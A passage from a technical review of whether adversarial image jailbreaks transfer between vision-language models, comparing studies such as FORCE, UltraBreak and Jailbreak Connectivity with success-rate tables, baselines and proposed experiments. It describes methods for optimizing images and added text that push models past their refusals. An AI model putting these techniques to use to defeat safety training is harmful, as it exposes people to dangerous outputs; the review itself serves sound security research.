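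Brittleness could be a separate cause. Cui and colleagues attribute poor transfer to sharp spikes in the loss, which make images overfit the attacked model. The copyright tests give this some support, since ordinary optimized images mostly failed on the 4-bit copy of LLaVA 1.5, whose representations were presumably close to the original's. If so, similar representations aren't always enough for transfer.

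### Similarity matters for text jailbreaks too

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open language models and found that a text jailbreak's chance of transferring depends considerably on the models' internal vectors. This suggests that the distinction between data and representations is not sharp.

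They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the prompts with the closest vectors in one model and checked how much these overlapped with the closest prompts in a second model. They measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

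They then made models more similar by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers, in this case only answers to harmless requests. The largest gain in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jailbreaks optimized on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it had imitated. This suggests that similarity causes transfer, though imitation might have changed the models in other relevant ways.

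*One Leak Away* (2025) trained a predictor on the internal vectors of the original Llama 2 Chat to predict whether a text jailbreak would transfer to fine-tuned versions of the model. The predictor was roughly 75% accurate or better on fine-tuned versions left out of its training.

These findings are compatible with the two-network result because they involve two kinds of similarity. Angell and colleagues measured whether models organize text in the same way, regardless of their coordinates, since rotating all of a model's vectors leaves each prompt's nearest neighbours unchanged. That similarity may be enough for a text jailbreak to transfer. A soft prompt also requires the two models to have the same coordinates. An image jailbreak falls in between because each connector maps images into its own language model's coordinates, but the connectors and language models must still handle unusual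 vectors in the same way.

A later version of Angell and colleagues' work, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, also reports that jailbreaks asking a model to adopt a persona transfer far more often than those written in cipher. It suggests that ciphers exploit quirks of individual models, while natural language relies on representations that models share. An optimized image that looks like noise may be more like a cipher than a persona prompt in this respect.

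### Where image jailbreaks should start to transfer

If the connector is the main barrier, image jailbreaks should transfer between VLMs whose connectors handle unusual vectors in similar ways. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred partially between near-copies but failed to transfer between the one-stage and two-stage models, which fits this prediction. Their ensemble results fit too, since the vectors have thousands of dimensions, which may be enough for one image to work on eight connectors and fail on a ninth. But these results were known before anyone proposed the explanation, so they aren't an independent test of it.

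The prediction would cover fine-tuned copies of a public VLM, as well as separate products whose developers reuse the same published connector and keep it frozen. Researchers could test this by training several VLMs around one frozen connector and checking whether image jailbreaks transfer between them more often than between otherwise identical VLMs with separate connectors. In the 2026 version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues write that aligning representations restores transfer for image jailbreaks. In the 2025 version, the VLM experiment behind this claim used inserted vectors, which is a much easier test, and no other team seems to have repeated it.

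Early-fusion models are a difficult case for this hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues didn't test them, though they think most of the largest frontier models are early-fusion. If the 7B and 30B Chameleon models share an image tokenizer, the tokenizer argument implies that images are shared data for them, so image jailbreaks should have a good chance of transferring. Yet the images that Rando and colleagues made for the 7B model never worked on the 30B model. Gupta and colleagues infer that the two models represent images differently, but they didn't measure this. If we treat every failed transfer as proof of such a difference, no result could count against the hypothesis. However, the 30B model is hard to jailbreak, so it provides only a weak test.

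The barrier might also weaken as models grow. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, well-trained models converge on equivalent representations, even when trained on different kinds of data. Gupta and colleagues suggest that if the hypothesis is right, a single representation-space attack might eventually work on many models.

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt a strong version of the hypothesis. The paper measures how similar each model's vectors are for the same pairs of photographs, then compares these similarities across models. They typically differed about eight times as much between CLIP and DINOv3, a later version of DINOv2, as between two sizes of DINOv3. A rotation would have preserved all of these similarities, so CLIP and DINOv3 differ by more than a rotation.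 Part of the gap may just reflect CLIP's tendency to give even unrelated pictures fairly similar vectors.

Their main argument is that pictures and captions contain different information, so larger models won't align vision and language representations. For image jailbreaks to transfer, two VLMs need to process the same image similarly, which is a less demanding requirement. The close agreement between the two sizes of DINOv3 suggests that this is possible for ordinary photographs, at least within a model family, but it may not extend to optimized images. Gupta and colleagues leave the effect of model size on alignment and transfer to future work, and the 2024 experiments can't settle it because their largest language models had only 13 billion parameters.

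## Would a larger set of surrogate models change the result?

A larger set of surrogate models probably wouldn't change the result by itself, although nobody seems to have tried dozens of varied VLMs. Larger ensembles reliably help attackers make a model misidentify what is in a picture, but the few tests on jailbreaks show little or no benefit.

### Why more surrogates ought to help

An image that has to work on many models can't rely on the quirks of any one of them, so it should depend on what they have in common. The 2016 experiments with ensembles of classifiers fit this idea.

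An attacker who optimizes an image on a sample of models hopes it will work on new models, much as a developer who trains a model on a sample of data hopes it will work on new data. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) formalizes this comparison by distinguishing an image's average loss over the models it was optimized on from its average loss over every model the attacker might face. A larger sample of models should bring the two averages closer.

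Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how quickly this should happen. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues of 2016.) Suppose the attacker draws $T$ surrogates at random from some population of models and finds the best image for them. When $T$ is very large, that image's average loss over the whole population exceeds the lowest possible value by roughly

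$$\frac{D}{2T}$$

where $D$ is the number of colour values in the image. Doubling the number of surrogates halves the excess.

### Why eight models were as easy to jailbreak as one

Since eight varied VLMs were no harder to jailbreak with one image than a single VLM, the eighth model seems to have added almost no constraint. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may simply give the optimizer too many degrees of freedom. They compare the number of possible images with the number of possible GCG strings. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take about $10^{104}$ values. Their images were 512 pixels wide and 512 high, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value:

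$$160{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{104} \qquad\qquad 256^{512\times512\times3} \approx 10^{1{,}894{,}000}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that only one image in $10^{1000}$ jailbreaks a given model, and that success on one model is independent of success on the others. About $10^{1{,}886{,}000}$ images would still jailbreak all eight models, so the optimizer would easily find one. But only one in $10^{1000}$ of those would also jailbreak a ninth model, the same fraction as among all images.

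If this is right, adding more VLMs is a poor way to make jailbreaks transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that ensembles probably can't constrain the image enough, and that attackers may need to restrict it directly or optimize it differently. Cui and colleagues later tried this by optimizing for patterns that survive random changes to the image.

### Can the number of possible images explain the failure?

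Schaeffer and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, and the number of possible images can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers take large images too. Liu and colleagues attacked classifiers with images of 224 by 224 pixels, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels in either direction. That allows 17 options for each of 150,528 values, or about $10^{185{,}000}$ possible images. Their images still transferred, and transferred better as the ensemble grew.

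The formula for the excess loss points the same way. With 64 surrogates and images of this size, it gives

$$\frac{150{,}528}{2\times 64} = 1{,}176$$

The losses in these experiments ran from about 0 to 10, so an excess of 1,176 is impossible. The formula only holds for very large ensembles, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers aren't independent random draws. Still, transfer needed far fewer surrogates than we would expect from the number of colour values. Most of the attacker's freedom to choose those values apparently doesn't matter in practice, perhaps because the classifiers respond to many of the same features.

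In a counterexample from the 2024 study, images of the same 512 by 512 size did transfer when the attacked models were near-copies of the target.

A weaker version of the conjecture could still be true. When many images work on the attacked models, nothing steers the optimizer toward one that would also work on other models, and the more freedom it has, the more model-specific solutions it can find. How much this matters would depend on how many solutions the models share. One obvious way to get many classifiers to label an image as a car is to make it look somewhat like a car, and Liu and colleagues found that their perturbations did look more like the target object as the ensemble grew. It's much less clear what a shared solution would look like for a jailbreak, beyond writing the request inside the picture.

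### Jailbreaks optimized against two or three models

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, mainly propose a new optimization method, but they also compare attacking one model with attacking two, using ordinary optimization. They optimized images against either LLaVA 1.5 alone or LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP together, then tested the images on held-out models with 100 harmful requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

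| Held-out model | LLaVA 1.5 attacked | LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP attacked |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 61 | 59 |
| Idefics3 | 53 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1 | 2 |

The rise from 53% to 60% on Idefics3 is the only sizeable change. With 100 requests, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points if we treat the two runs as independent, so chance could easily explain the rise. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ensemble failed to improve transfer consistently, in line with the 2024 result. But they added only one surrogate, and it wasn't very different from the original, since both are built on Vicuna.

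The attacker got up to 100 tries at each request, each with a different image, so the rates of 53% to 61% don't necessarily show strong transfer or contradict the 2024 study. With one image per request, the single-model attack succeeded 26% of the time on LLaVA-1.6, 36% on Idefics3 and 1% on Qwen2.5-VL. The comparison also doesn't include an unoptimized image as a baseline. A model that complied in 2% of tries regardless of the image would have an 87% chance of complying at least once in 100 independent tries.

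Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, do report baselines without an attack. They optimized images against three of four VLMs at a time and tested them on the fourth. They did this once with a single target reply and once with several. The table gives the percentage of replies that a version of Llama-Guard judged unsafe, with a GCG text string for comparison.

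| Held-out model | No attack | Images optimized on the other three | GCG string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 1.9 | 2.1 to 2.3 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.9 | 5.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 3.4 | 2.1 to 2.6 | 40.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 18.5 | 31.4 to 32.2 | 33.2 |

The same images got unsafe replies 24% to 96% of the time on the models they were optimized against. The table shows a substantial rise in unsafe replies only on LLaVA 1.5, which had the weakest defences, although the paper presents its attack as transferring between models. That rise of about 13 points may be real transfer, but the no-attack baseline used the question alone, so part of the rise could come from adding any image. Rahmatullaev and colleagues also don't report transfer from one or two surrogates, so we can't tell whether the third helped.

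### Studies with up to 64 surrogates

Researchers have gone well past eight surrogates, but they were trying to change what a model sees, not to jailbreak it. Liu and colleagues optimized images against ensembles of 1 to 64 classifiers so that other models would see a chosen object, such as a cat or a ship. The success rate (ASR) on held-out classifiers followed a simple pattern:

$$\text{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

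Here $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore added about the same number of percentage points. The same pattern appeared on three open VLMs, though the size of the gain varied a lot between models and objects.

They then switched to 12 CLIP models as surrogates and tested commercial VLMs. Under the looser of two limits on image changes, GPT-4o mentioned the chosen object in 52% to 99% of its descriptions, depending on the object. None of these tests required a model to do something its developer had trained it to refuse.

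In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit with up to 64 CLIP encoders. They optimized one faint pattern that makes models misread any picture it is added to. The table shows how much the pattern reduced performance, in percent. The first results column covers nine held-out CLIP encoders classifying pictures, and the others cover two VLMs writing captions.

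| Encoders in the pool | CLIP encoders, accuracy | LLaVA, caption score | BLIP-2, caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 69.2 | 21.0 | 44.8 |
| 32 | 73.6 | 24.2 | 52.9 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 29.6 | 64.1 |

So a single pattern can work on many pictures and on VLMs whose vision backbones the attacker never used. To do this, the attacker only has to make the vision backbone produce misleading vectors. The language model then describes the wrong thing, even though it is working normally. A jailbreak has to change the language model's own behavior, and neither study tested that.

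Even for attacks on what a model sees, the number of surrogates isn't the main factor. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with only three CLIP surrogates. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 60% of the time with one surrogate, compared with 46% for a rival method with three. The choice of surrogates also matters. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), four carefully chosen CLIP models gave clear gains with plain averaging. CLIP models that divide the image into larger patches worked best against Claude 3.7, while those with smaller patches worked best against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.

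If jailbreak transfer followed the logarithmic pattern, going from eight surrogates to 64 would add only as much transfer as going from one to eight, since each is three doublings. The first three doublings produced no visible transfer between varied VLMs. Even if each had added one percentage point, too little to notice in the 2024 experiments, the next three would add only three more. But the pattern may not apply to jailbreaks. Transfer could stay near zero until an ensemble reaches some critical size, and experiments that stopped at eight surrogates can't rule this out.

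Another difference between classifiers and VLMs suggests that eight models were too few to constrain the image much. As Liu and colleagues added classifiers, the models' gradients increasingly conflicted. With a common optimizer that averages the gradients, they eventually cancelled out and progress stopped, so the team used optimizers designed to find directions shared across the models' gradients. Schaeffer and colleagues saw no such slowdown with eight VLMs. A slowdown with 30 or 60 would suggest that the extra models had begun to constrain the image, but it would also mean that a simple optimizer might fail for a reason unrelated to transfer.

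### The cost of attacking many models

Memory requirements are one likely reason nobody has tried this with jailbreaks. CLIP encoders are small, while every VLM in an ensemble includes a language model with billions of parameters. Lin and colleagues needed about 33 gigabytes of memory to attack one 7-billion-parameter VLM. Attacking 64 at once would take roughly 2,100 gigabytes, about the memory of 26 data-center GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

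An attacker can use only some of the surrogate models at each step. Huang and colleagues mostly picked the encoders that their pattern was fooling least at that point, and occasionally picked neglected ones. Using one of 16 encoders per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes a similar approach for classifiers. In one test, using two of four surrogates per step gave a success rate of 44.4%, compared with 45.2% for all four, and cut the time from 5.4 minutes to 3.1. This approach might make large ensembles of VLMs practical.

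Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, also consider that optimizing directly against many VLMs takes too much compute. They attack one VLM directly and replace each of the others with two small CLIP-based classifiers, which predict whether an image will get past the model's refusals and whether the answer will be harmful. On GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they report success rates 25 and 27 percentage points higher than those of a method that puts the request inside a picture. But the classifiers learn from a model's actual responses to jailbreak images, so an image optimized with them isn't a clean test of transfer to a model the attacker has never queried. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) also used feedback from the target in an earlier attack on classifiers. With 20 surrogates, the attack needed only three queries on average when the attacker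 adjusted the weight given to each surrogate after each answer.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive repeat of the 2024 test would measure transfer from ensembles of, say, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 VLMs to the same set of held-out models. Liu and colleagues found that results for small ensembles depended heavily on which models they picked, so the test would need several randomly chosen ensembles of each size.

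The surrogates would have to be varied. Sixty-four Prismatic models would share training code and often a language model, so they might give the optimizer little more information than eight did. Separately developed families such as Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 would be a better starting point, with whole families held out of the ensembles as targets. Adding a near-copy of one surrogate to the targets would confirm that the experiment can detect transfer, and trying a text jailbreak on the other targets would show whether they can be jailbroken at all.

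The test would also need far more requests than the 104 in the AdvBench test set. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30% on a single model at the 5% significance level, it would need about 1,200 requests per condition. The Generated dataset's 12,000 test requests would be more than enough. Each target should receive the same starting image before and after optimization, and the judge should count only replies that would help someone do harm.

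Researchers could also test the degrees-of-freedom conjecture by repeating the experiment while limiting how many colour values the optimizer can change independently. If the conjecture is right, images optimized on small ensembles should start to transfer once that number is low enough, and the surrogates should become noticeably harder to jailbreak at about the same point.

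## Does better optimization make the images transfer?

Better optimization can make image jailbreaks transfer between small open VLMs. The best evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who optimized one image on one model and found that it also jailbroke several others that nearly always refused without the image. This is an exception to the 2024 result. The evidence on commercial models is much weaker, partly because some researchers give no baseline, add persuasive text to the requests, or let the attack learn from the target's answers.

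### The sharp-valley explanation

Lin and colleagues tested how easily an ordinary image jailbreak breaks. They optimized images on LLaVA 1.5, then made small changes to the image or the model and measured the loss again. The attack stopped working when they shifted the pixels by 0.03 in the most damaging direction (about 8 of 256 brightness levels, if pixel values run from 0 to 1) or shifted the model's weights by 0.0002.

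Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, with each image as a location and its loss as the height. A successful jailbreak lies at the bottom of a valley. If the valley is sharp, meaning its walls are steep, a small change to the image can ruin the attack.

A short calculation shows why sharpness could matter for transfer. Suppose the attacked model has weights $\theta$ and the held-out model has slightly different weights, $\theta + \Delta$. Optimization has pushed the loss on the attacked model almost to zero. The loss can't be negative, so it must also be almost flat at that point, and for a small $\Delta$ only the curvature $h$ matters:

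$$L(\text{image}, \theta + \Delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, h\, \lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

If the jailbreak works as long as the loss stays below some level $\ell$, it survives any shift up to

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{h}}$$

An image with a quarter of the curvature therefore survives a shift twice as large.

This is a good explanation for failures on near-copies, such as fine-tuned models or models with rounded weights, but it works less well for models from different developers. LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL have different numbers of weights in different arrangements, so no small $\Delta$ turns one into the other. A flatter valley would help an image transfer between such models only if flatter solutions also happened to rely on features that many models share.

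Lin and colleagues think better optimization does make the images transfer, and they looked for the features that make ordinary jailbreak images fragile. They gradually mixed the model's internal vectors for a jailbreak image with those for a natural photograph. At layer 31, near the end of the model, the attack still worked when the photograph made up 40% of the mix. At layer 11, it worked only when the jailbreak image made up more than 90%. They found that the longer they optimized an image, the more it relied on very fine detail, which carries little of a picture's meaning.

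Their method, FORCE, looks for images that keep working across a wider neighbourhood, especially in the early layers, and tones down fine detail that has too much influence. The resulting images were in flatter regions and transferred slightly better. But Lin and colleagues don't report whether flatter images transfer better than sharper ones made with the same method, which would test the explanation more directly.

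### FORCE brings small gains

The table gives results, in percentages, on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful requests, with LLaVA 1.5 as the only surrogate. In the first two results columns, a request counts as a success if any of 100 images works. In the last two, the attacker gets one image.

| Held-out model | Ordinary, 100 images | FORCE, 100 images | Ordinary, one image | FORCE, one image |
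|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 61 | 69 | 26 | 26 |
| InstructBLIP | 84 | 92 | 53 | 55 |
| Idefics3 | 53 | 64 | 36 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With only 100 requests, most of these differences could be chance, but FORCE's gain over ordinary optimization is probably real on some models. Lin and colleagues tested eight models on three sets of requests. With 100 images, FORCE did better than ordinary optimization in 22 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other two. On the 520 requests in AdvBench, it raised success on LLaVA-1.6 from 35% to 44%, a gain of nearly three standard errors.

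The gain may have little to do with the diagnosis, though. The team also tried randomly transforming the image during optimization, a technique borrowed from attacks on classifiers. This gave 65% on LLaVA-1.6, 62% on Idefics3 and 9% on Qwen2.5-VL, so an older and simpler method achieved at least half of FORCE's gain on each model.

Success rates on closed models are close to zero. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% on the three commercial models, but this figure is relative, so going from one success to two would count as a 100% improvement. Some of the successes are also mild. Their example from GPT-5 is harm-reduction advice about cannabis, and their example from Claude recommends licensed professionals for controlling pest birds.

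The lack of a no-attack baseline matters most for the models with the highest scores. Cui and colleagues later found that the same version of LLaVA-1.6 complied with 21% of AdvBench requests with no attack. The rate would be higher with 100 tries per request, so FORCE's 44% might include little or no transfer. Comparing FORCE with ordinary images still shows that the choice of image makes some difference.

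Llama 3.2 Vision is a more useful target because it hardly ever complied. GCG text strings that the team optimized on a Mistral language model jailbroke it on 13% of requests, while the improved images from FORCE succeeded on 2%.

### UltraBreak: one surrogate and one image

Cui and colleagues presented a more successful method, UltraBreak, at ICLR 2026, a year after the negative result appeared at the same conference. They repeatedly move, rotate and resize the image during optimization and penalize speckled noise, so the image can't depend on exact pixel values. They also reward replies close in meaning to the target reply, whereas ordinary optimization rewards only the exact words. They add an instruction to the typed request that pushes the model to comply.

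The team optimized one image on Qwen2-VL and tested it on five other open models. They also reran two older attacks with Qwen2-VL as the surrogate. Qi and colleagues' method optimizes an image on hateful text, and UMK optimizes an image and a text string together. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that succeeded according to a judge model, and includes a test of UltraBreak's added text with no image.

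| Model | No attack | Qi and colleagues' method | UMK | UltraBreak, text only | UltraBreak, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (attacked) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 70.0 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 16.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.1 | not tested | 30.4 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 30.0 |

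On the five held-out models, UltraBreak averaged 52%, compared with 6% for no attack and about 5% for each of the older methods.

Of the two older methods, UMK succeeded on 70% of requests on the model it attacked but did no better than the baseline on the other models. This is a good independent replication of the 2024 finding on newer models. The image made with Qi and colleagues' method didn't work even on the attacked model, so its failure on the others isn't evidence about transfer.

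### How much of this is the image?

On LLaVA-1.6, UltraBreak's added text by itself raised the success rate from 21% to 91%, and the image added less than two points. The increase to 93% is therefore almost entirely due to the text, although the final figure alone would look like UltraBreak's best case of transfer.

On Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, the text alone had a success rate of 0.4%, and adding the image raised it to 36%. On GLM-4.1V, the text made no difference and the image added 28 percentage points. These two results are the best evidence for transfer in the literature on image jailbreaks, because both models almost always refused when the image was absent, even with the added text.

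For the four held-out models with a text-only test, the average gain over no attack splits like this, in percentage points:

$$\underbrace{51.3}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{19.7}_{\text{adding the text}} + \underbrace{31.6}_{\text{then adding the image}}$$

An odd-looking picture isn't enough to produce this effect, although some VLMs become less cautious when a request comes with a picture. Cui and colleagues don't report a test with the added text and a blank image, but they tested something close to it. An image optimized without the movement, resizing and noise penalty, used with the same text, succeeded on 63% of AdvBench requests on the attacked model but only 2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9% on GLM-4.1V. The image made with Qi and colleagues' method also had little effect on the held-out models, changing their AdvBench scores by no more than two points.

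SafeBench, another set of harmful requests, is a less reliable test. The same useless image lowered LLaVA-1.6's score there by 23 points and raised GLM-4.1V's by 22. UltraBreak averaged 71% on the five held-out models, compared with 41% for no attack, but a 20-point shift on one of these models is weak evidence.

The replies also seem useful to an attacker. Cui and colleagues scored the AdvBench replies with StrongREJECT, a grader that rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.02 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. These scores are modest, but they show that the models gave some harmful content beyond agreeing to help.

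The team didn't report results for the image with a plain request. They optimized the image together with the added instruction, so the two may work only as a pair. They tried three versions of one phrase in the instruction and got similar results on GLM-4.1V, between 66% and 72% on SafeBench, so the exact phrase doesn't matter much, but all three versions had the same purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues used plain requests, so part of the difference between the two studies may come from the added instruction making the model easier to jailbreak with an image.

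The surrogate and two of the targets also come from the Qwen family. Cui and colleagues point out that the three models had separate training pipelines, and GLM-4.1V comes from a different developer. Similarity within the Qwen family could explain why Qwen-VL-Chat was so vulnerable, but not the whole result.

### Why did UltraBreak work?

Cui and colleagues give a similar explanation to the sharp-valley one, arguing that demanding exact words makes the loss landscape spiky and that rewarding similar meanings makes it smoother. Their plots look smoother, but each shows only a two-dimensional slice of a space with about 150,000 dimensions, and the two losses aren't on the same scale. The meaning-based loss ranges from 0 to 2, while the ordinary loss has no upper limit, so we'd expect the ordinary one to have taller spikes.

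Their experiments with parts of the method removed are more informative. The table gives percentage success rates on AdvBench, all measured with the added text.

| Image | Qwen2-VL (attacked) | Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen2.5-VL | GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Meaning-based loss only | 63 | 28 | 2 | 9 |
| Image restrictions only | 58 | 52 | 3 | 17 |
| Both | 73 | 72 | 36 | 30 |

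Used alone, the smoother loss and the restrictions each gave almost no transfer to Qwen2.5-VL. Combining them worked far better. This suggests that the restrictions steer the optimizer towards images that could transfer, and that the smoother loss helps it find one. If so, sharpness hinders the search more than it directly causes transfer to fail, which differs from what Lin and colleagues propose.

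With the restrictions, the image also developed shapes resembling letters, whereas without them it had no visible structure. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because many VLMs have learned to read text and recognize patterns. This would fit the idea that attacks transfer when they resemble something the models saw in training.

The result also supports Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 suggestion that an attacker might need to restrict the image directly. UltraBreak's restricted images transferred with one surrogate, while the unrestricted images in the 2024 study failed to transfer with eight. No other team seems to have published a rerun of UltraBreak yet, and one on the Prismatic models would be worthwhile.

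### UltraBreak on closed models

For commercial models, Cui and colleagues removed the most harmful requests and used a milder version of the added instruction. They first tested three small, cheap models, then the much larger GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a subset of SafeBench and AdvBench. The figures are percentages.

| Model | No attack | Qi and colleagues' method | UMK | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
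| GPT-4.1-nano | 26 | 22 | 38 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 | 12 | 6 | 42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 20 | 16 | 20 |

On the three small models, the average rose from 20% to 32%. Judging from the percentages, each model probably received about 50 requests. If so, the standard error of the average gain is about 5 points, and the 12-point gain is probably not due to chance, though the gain on any one model could be.

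The added text might explain the whole gain. Cui and colleagues ran the text-only test on open models but not on closed ones. On the open held-out models, the text's effect ranged from a loss of 38 points (GLM-4.1V on SafeBench) to a gain of 70 (LLaVA-1.6 on AdvBench), so a gain of 12 points is well within that range. UMK also adds text, and it did almost as well as UltraBreak on GPT-4.1-nano even though its image hadn't transferred to the open models. An easy way to check would be to run the same requests on the closed models with the text and a blank image.

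On the two larger models, UltraBreak gained only 2 points on GPT-5 and lost 10 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between these models and their surrogate. In their tests on open Qwen models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and got worse with a larger target. That's plausible, but large commercial models also differ in their safety training and may have separate filters, so size is only one possible explanation.

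### Jailbreak Connectivity learns from its targets

Zhang and colleagues report much higher success on newer commercial models. In tests from September and October 2026, their method, Jailbreak Connectivity, succeeded on 42% of requests on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep, which writes the request inside a picture, succeeded on 17% and 20%. The requests included financial, legal and health advice, which Cui and colleagues had dropped from SafeBench because models disagree about whether such answers are harmful. Without those three categories, Jailbreak Connectivity's averages are almost the same, at 40% and 47%.

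The method starts with two images that jailbreak the surrogate and finds a curved path between them along which every image also jailbreaks it. It then guides the path using the two small classifiers that stand in for each of the other targets.

Those classifiers learn from the target's own answers, so success doesn't count as transfer in the 2024 sense, where images were made without any information about the held-out models they were tested on. The method may still be a practical attack, since anyone who can send images to a commercial model can collect its answers.

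Tests on open models show how much the classifiers contribute. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL as the surrogate and also reran FORCE. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Attack | Qwen3-VL (attacked) | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request text alone | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Full method | 75 | 70 | 79 |
| Without the answer-or-refuse classifier | 76 | 39 | 56 |
| Without the harmful-answer classifier | 79 | 55 | 54 |
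| Without the path | 29 | 28 | 35 |
| FORCE | 73 | 66 | 75 |

Removing either classifier lowered success on the two targets by 15 to 31 points and didn't hurt the attack on Qwen3-VL. So a good part of the apparent transfer depends on information from the targets. The team doesn't report a version without both classifiers, which would have come closest to testing ordinary transfer.

The FORCE result is the strangest in the paper. FORCE uses no information from its targets, yet it reached 66% and 75% on models that complied with only 5% of the requests as plain text. If correct, this is stronger evidence of transfer than anything in FORCE's own paper, where 100 images per request produced 11% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Llama 3.2 Vision. The two papers used different surrogates, targets, requests and judges, any of which could affect the results, but a difference this large needs to be replicated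 before anyone relies on it.

Zhang and colleagues also made a universal image, which succeeded on 34 of 40 new requests on Qwen3-VL and an average of 22 of 40 on InternVL3.5. They don't give a baseline for those requests, and their formula for universal images includes the classifiers, so this isn't a clear exception to the 2024 result either.

Their path complicates the sharp-valley picture. A straight line between two jailbreak images passed through a region of high loss, and 9 of 21 images sampled along it failed, while all 21 on the curved path worked. Successful images can therefore be connected rather than isolated. This is compatible with what Lin and colleagues found, since a long, winding valley can still have steep walls. But it suggests that measuring the loss in a few directions around one image gives a poor idea of the whole region.

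The paper has no baseline for closed models. Beating FigStep, another attack, by 25 points doesn't show how often the model would have complied if given a plain request or an ordinary picture.

### Two more tests from 2026

In *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated a picture related to each harmful request, then changed it faintly using only a CLIP model. The attack succeeded 60% of the time on MiniGPT-4, compared with 45% for the same pictures unchanged and 46% for the pictures with random noise added. The original pictures therefore account for three-quarters of the attack's success rate, which readers could not have known without this control experiment.

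The remaining 15 points may be a real effect of optimization, but the choice of judge mattered about as much. With other judges, the attack's success rate ranged from 65% when a language model assessed the replies to 77% when five people decided by majority vote. On closed models the attack averaged 52%, including 69% on Gemini, but the team didn't test the unchanged pictures on those models. If they respond as MiniGPT-4 did, most of that success could also come from the pictures themselves.

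*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) came closer to the 2024 set-up by optimizing one universal image on Qwen-VL. The image is designed to make the model pay less attention to the opening part of its input, which holds the developer's instructions and the markers that separate speakers. This worked well on Qwen-VL itself. When the researchers artificially restored that attention, the success rate fell from 88% to 26%, so the loss of attention seems to be how the attack works.

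Other VLMs also have such an opening part, so a shared weakness is plausible, but the evidence for transfer is inconsistent. The main text reports success rates of 52% on GPT-4o, 40% on Claude 3.5 and 55% on Gemini 1.5, but the averages in the appendix are about 17%, 30% and 35%. Neither set includes a no-attack baseline. The paper also lists among its limitations that the method was evaluated with white-box access, and it leaves black-box attacks to future work. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the numbers shouldn't count for much as evidence for or against transfer.

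### The tests side by side

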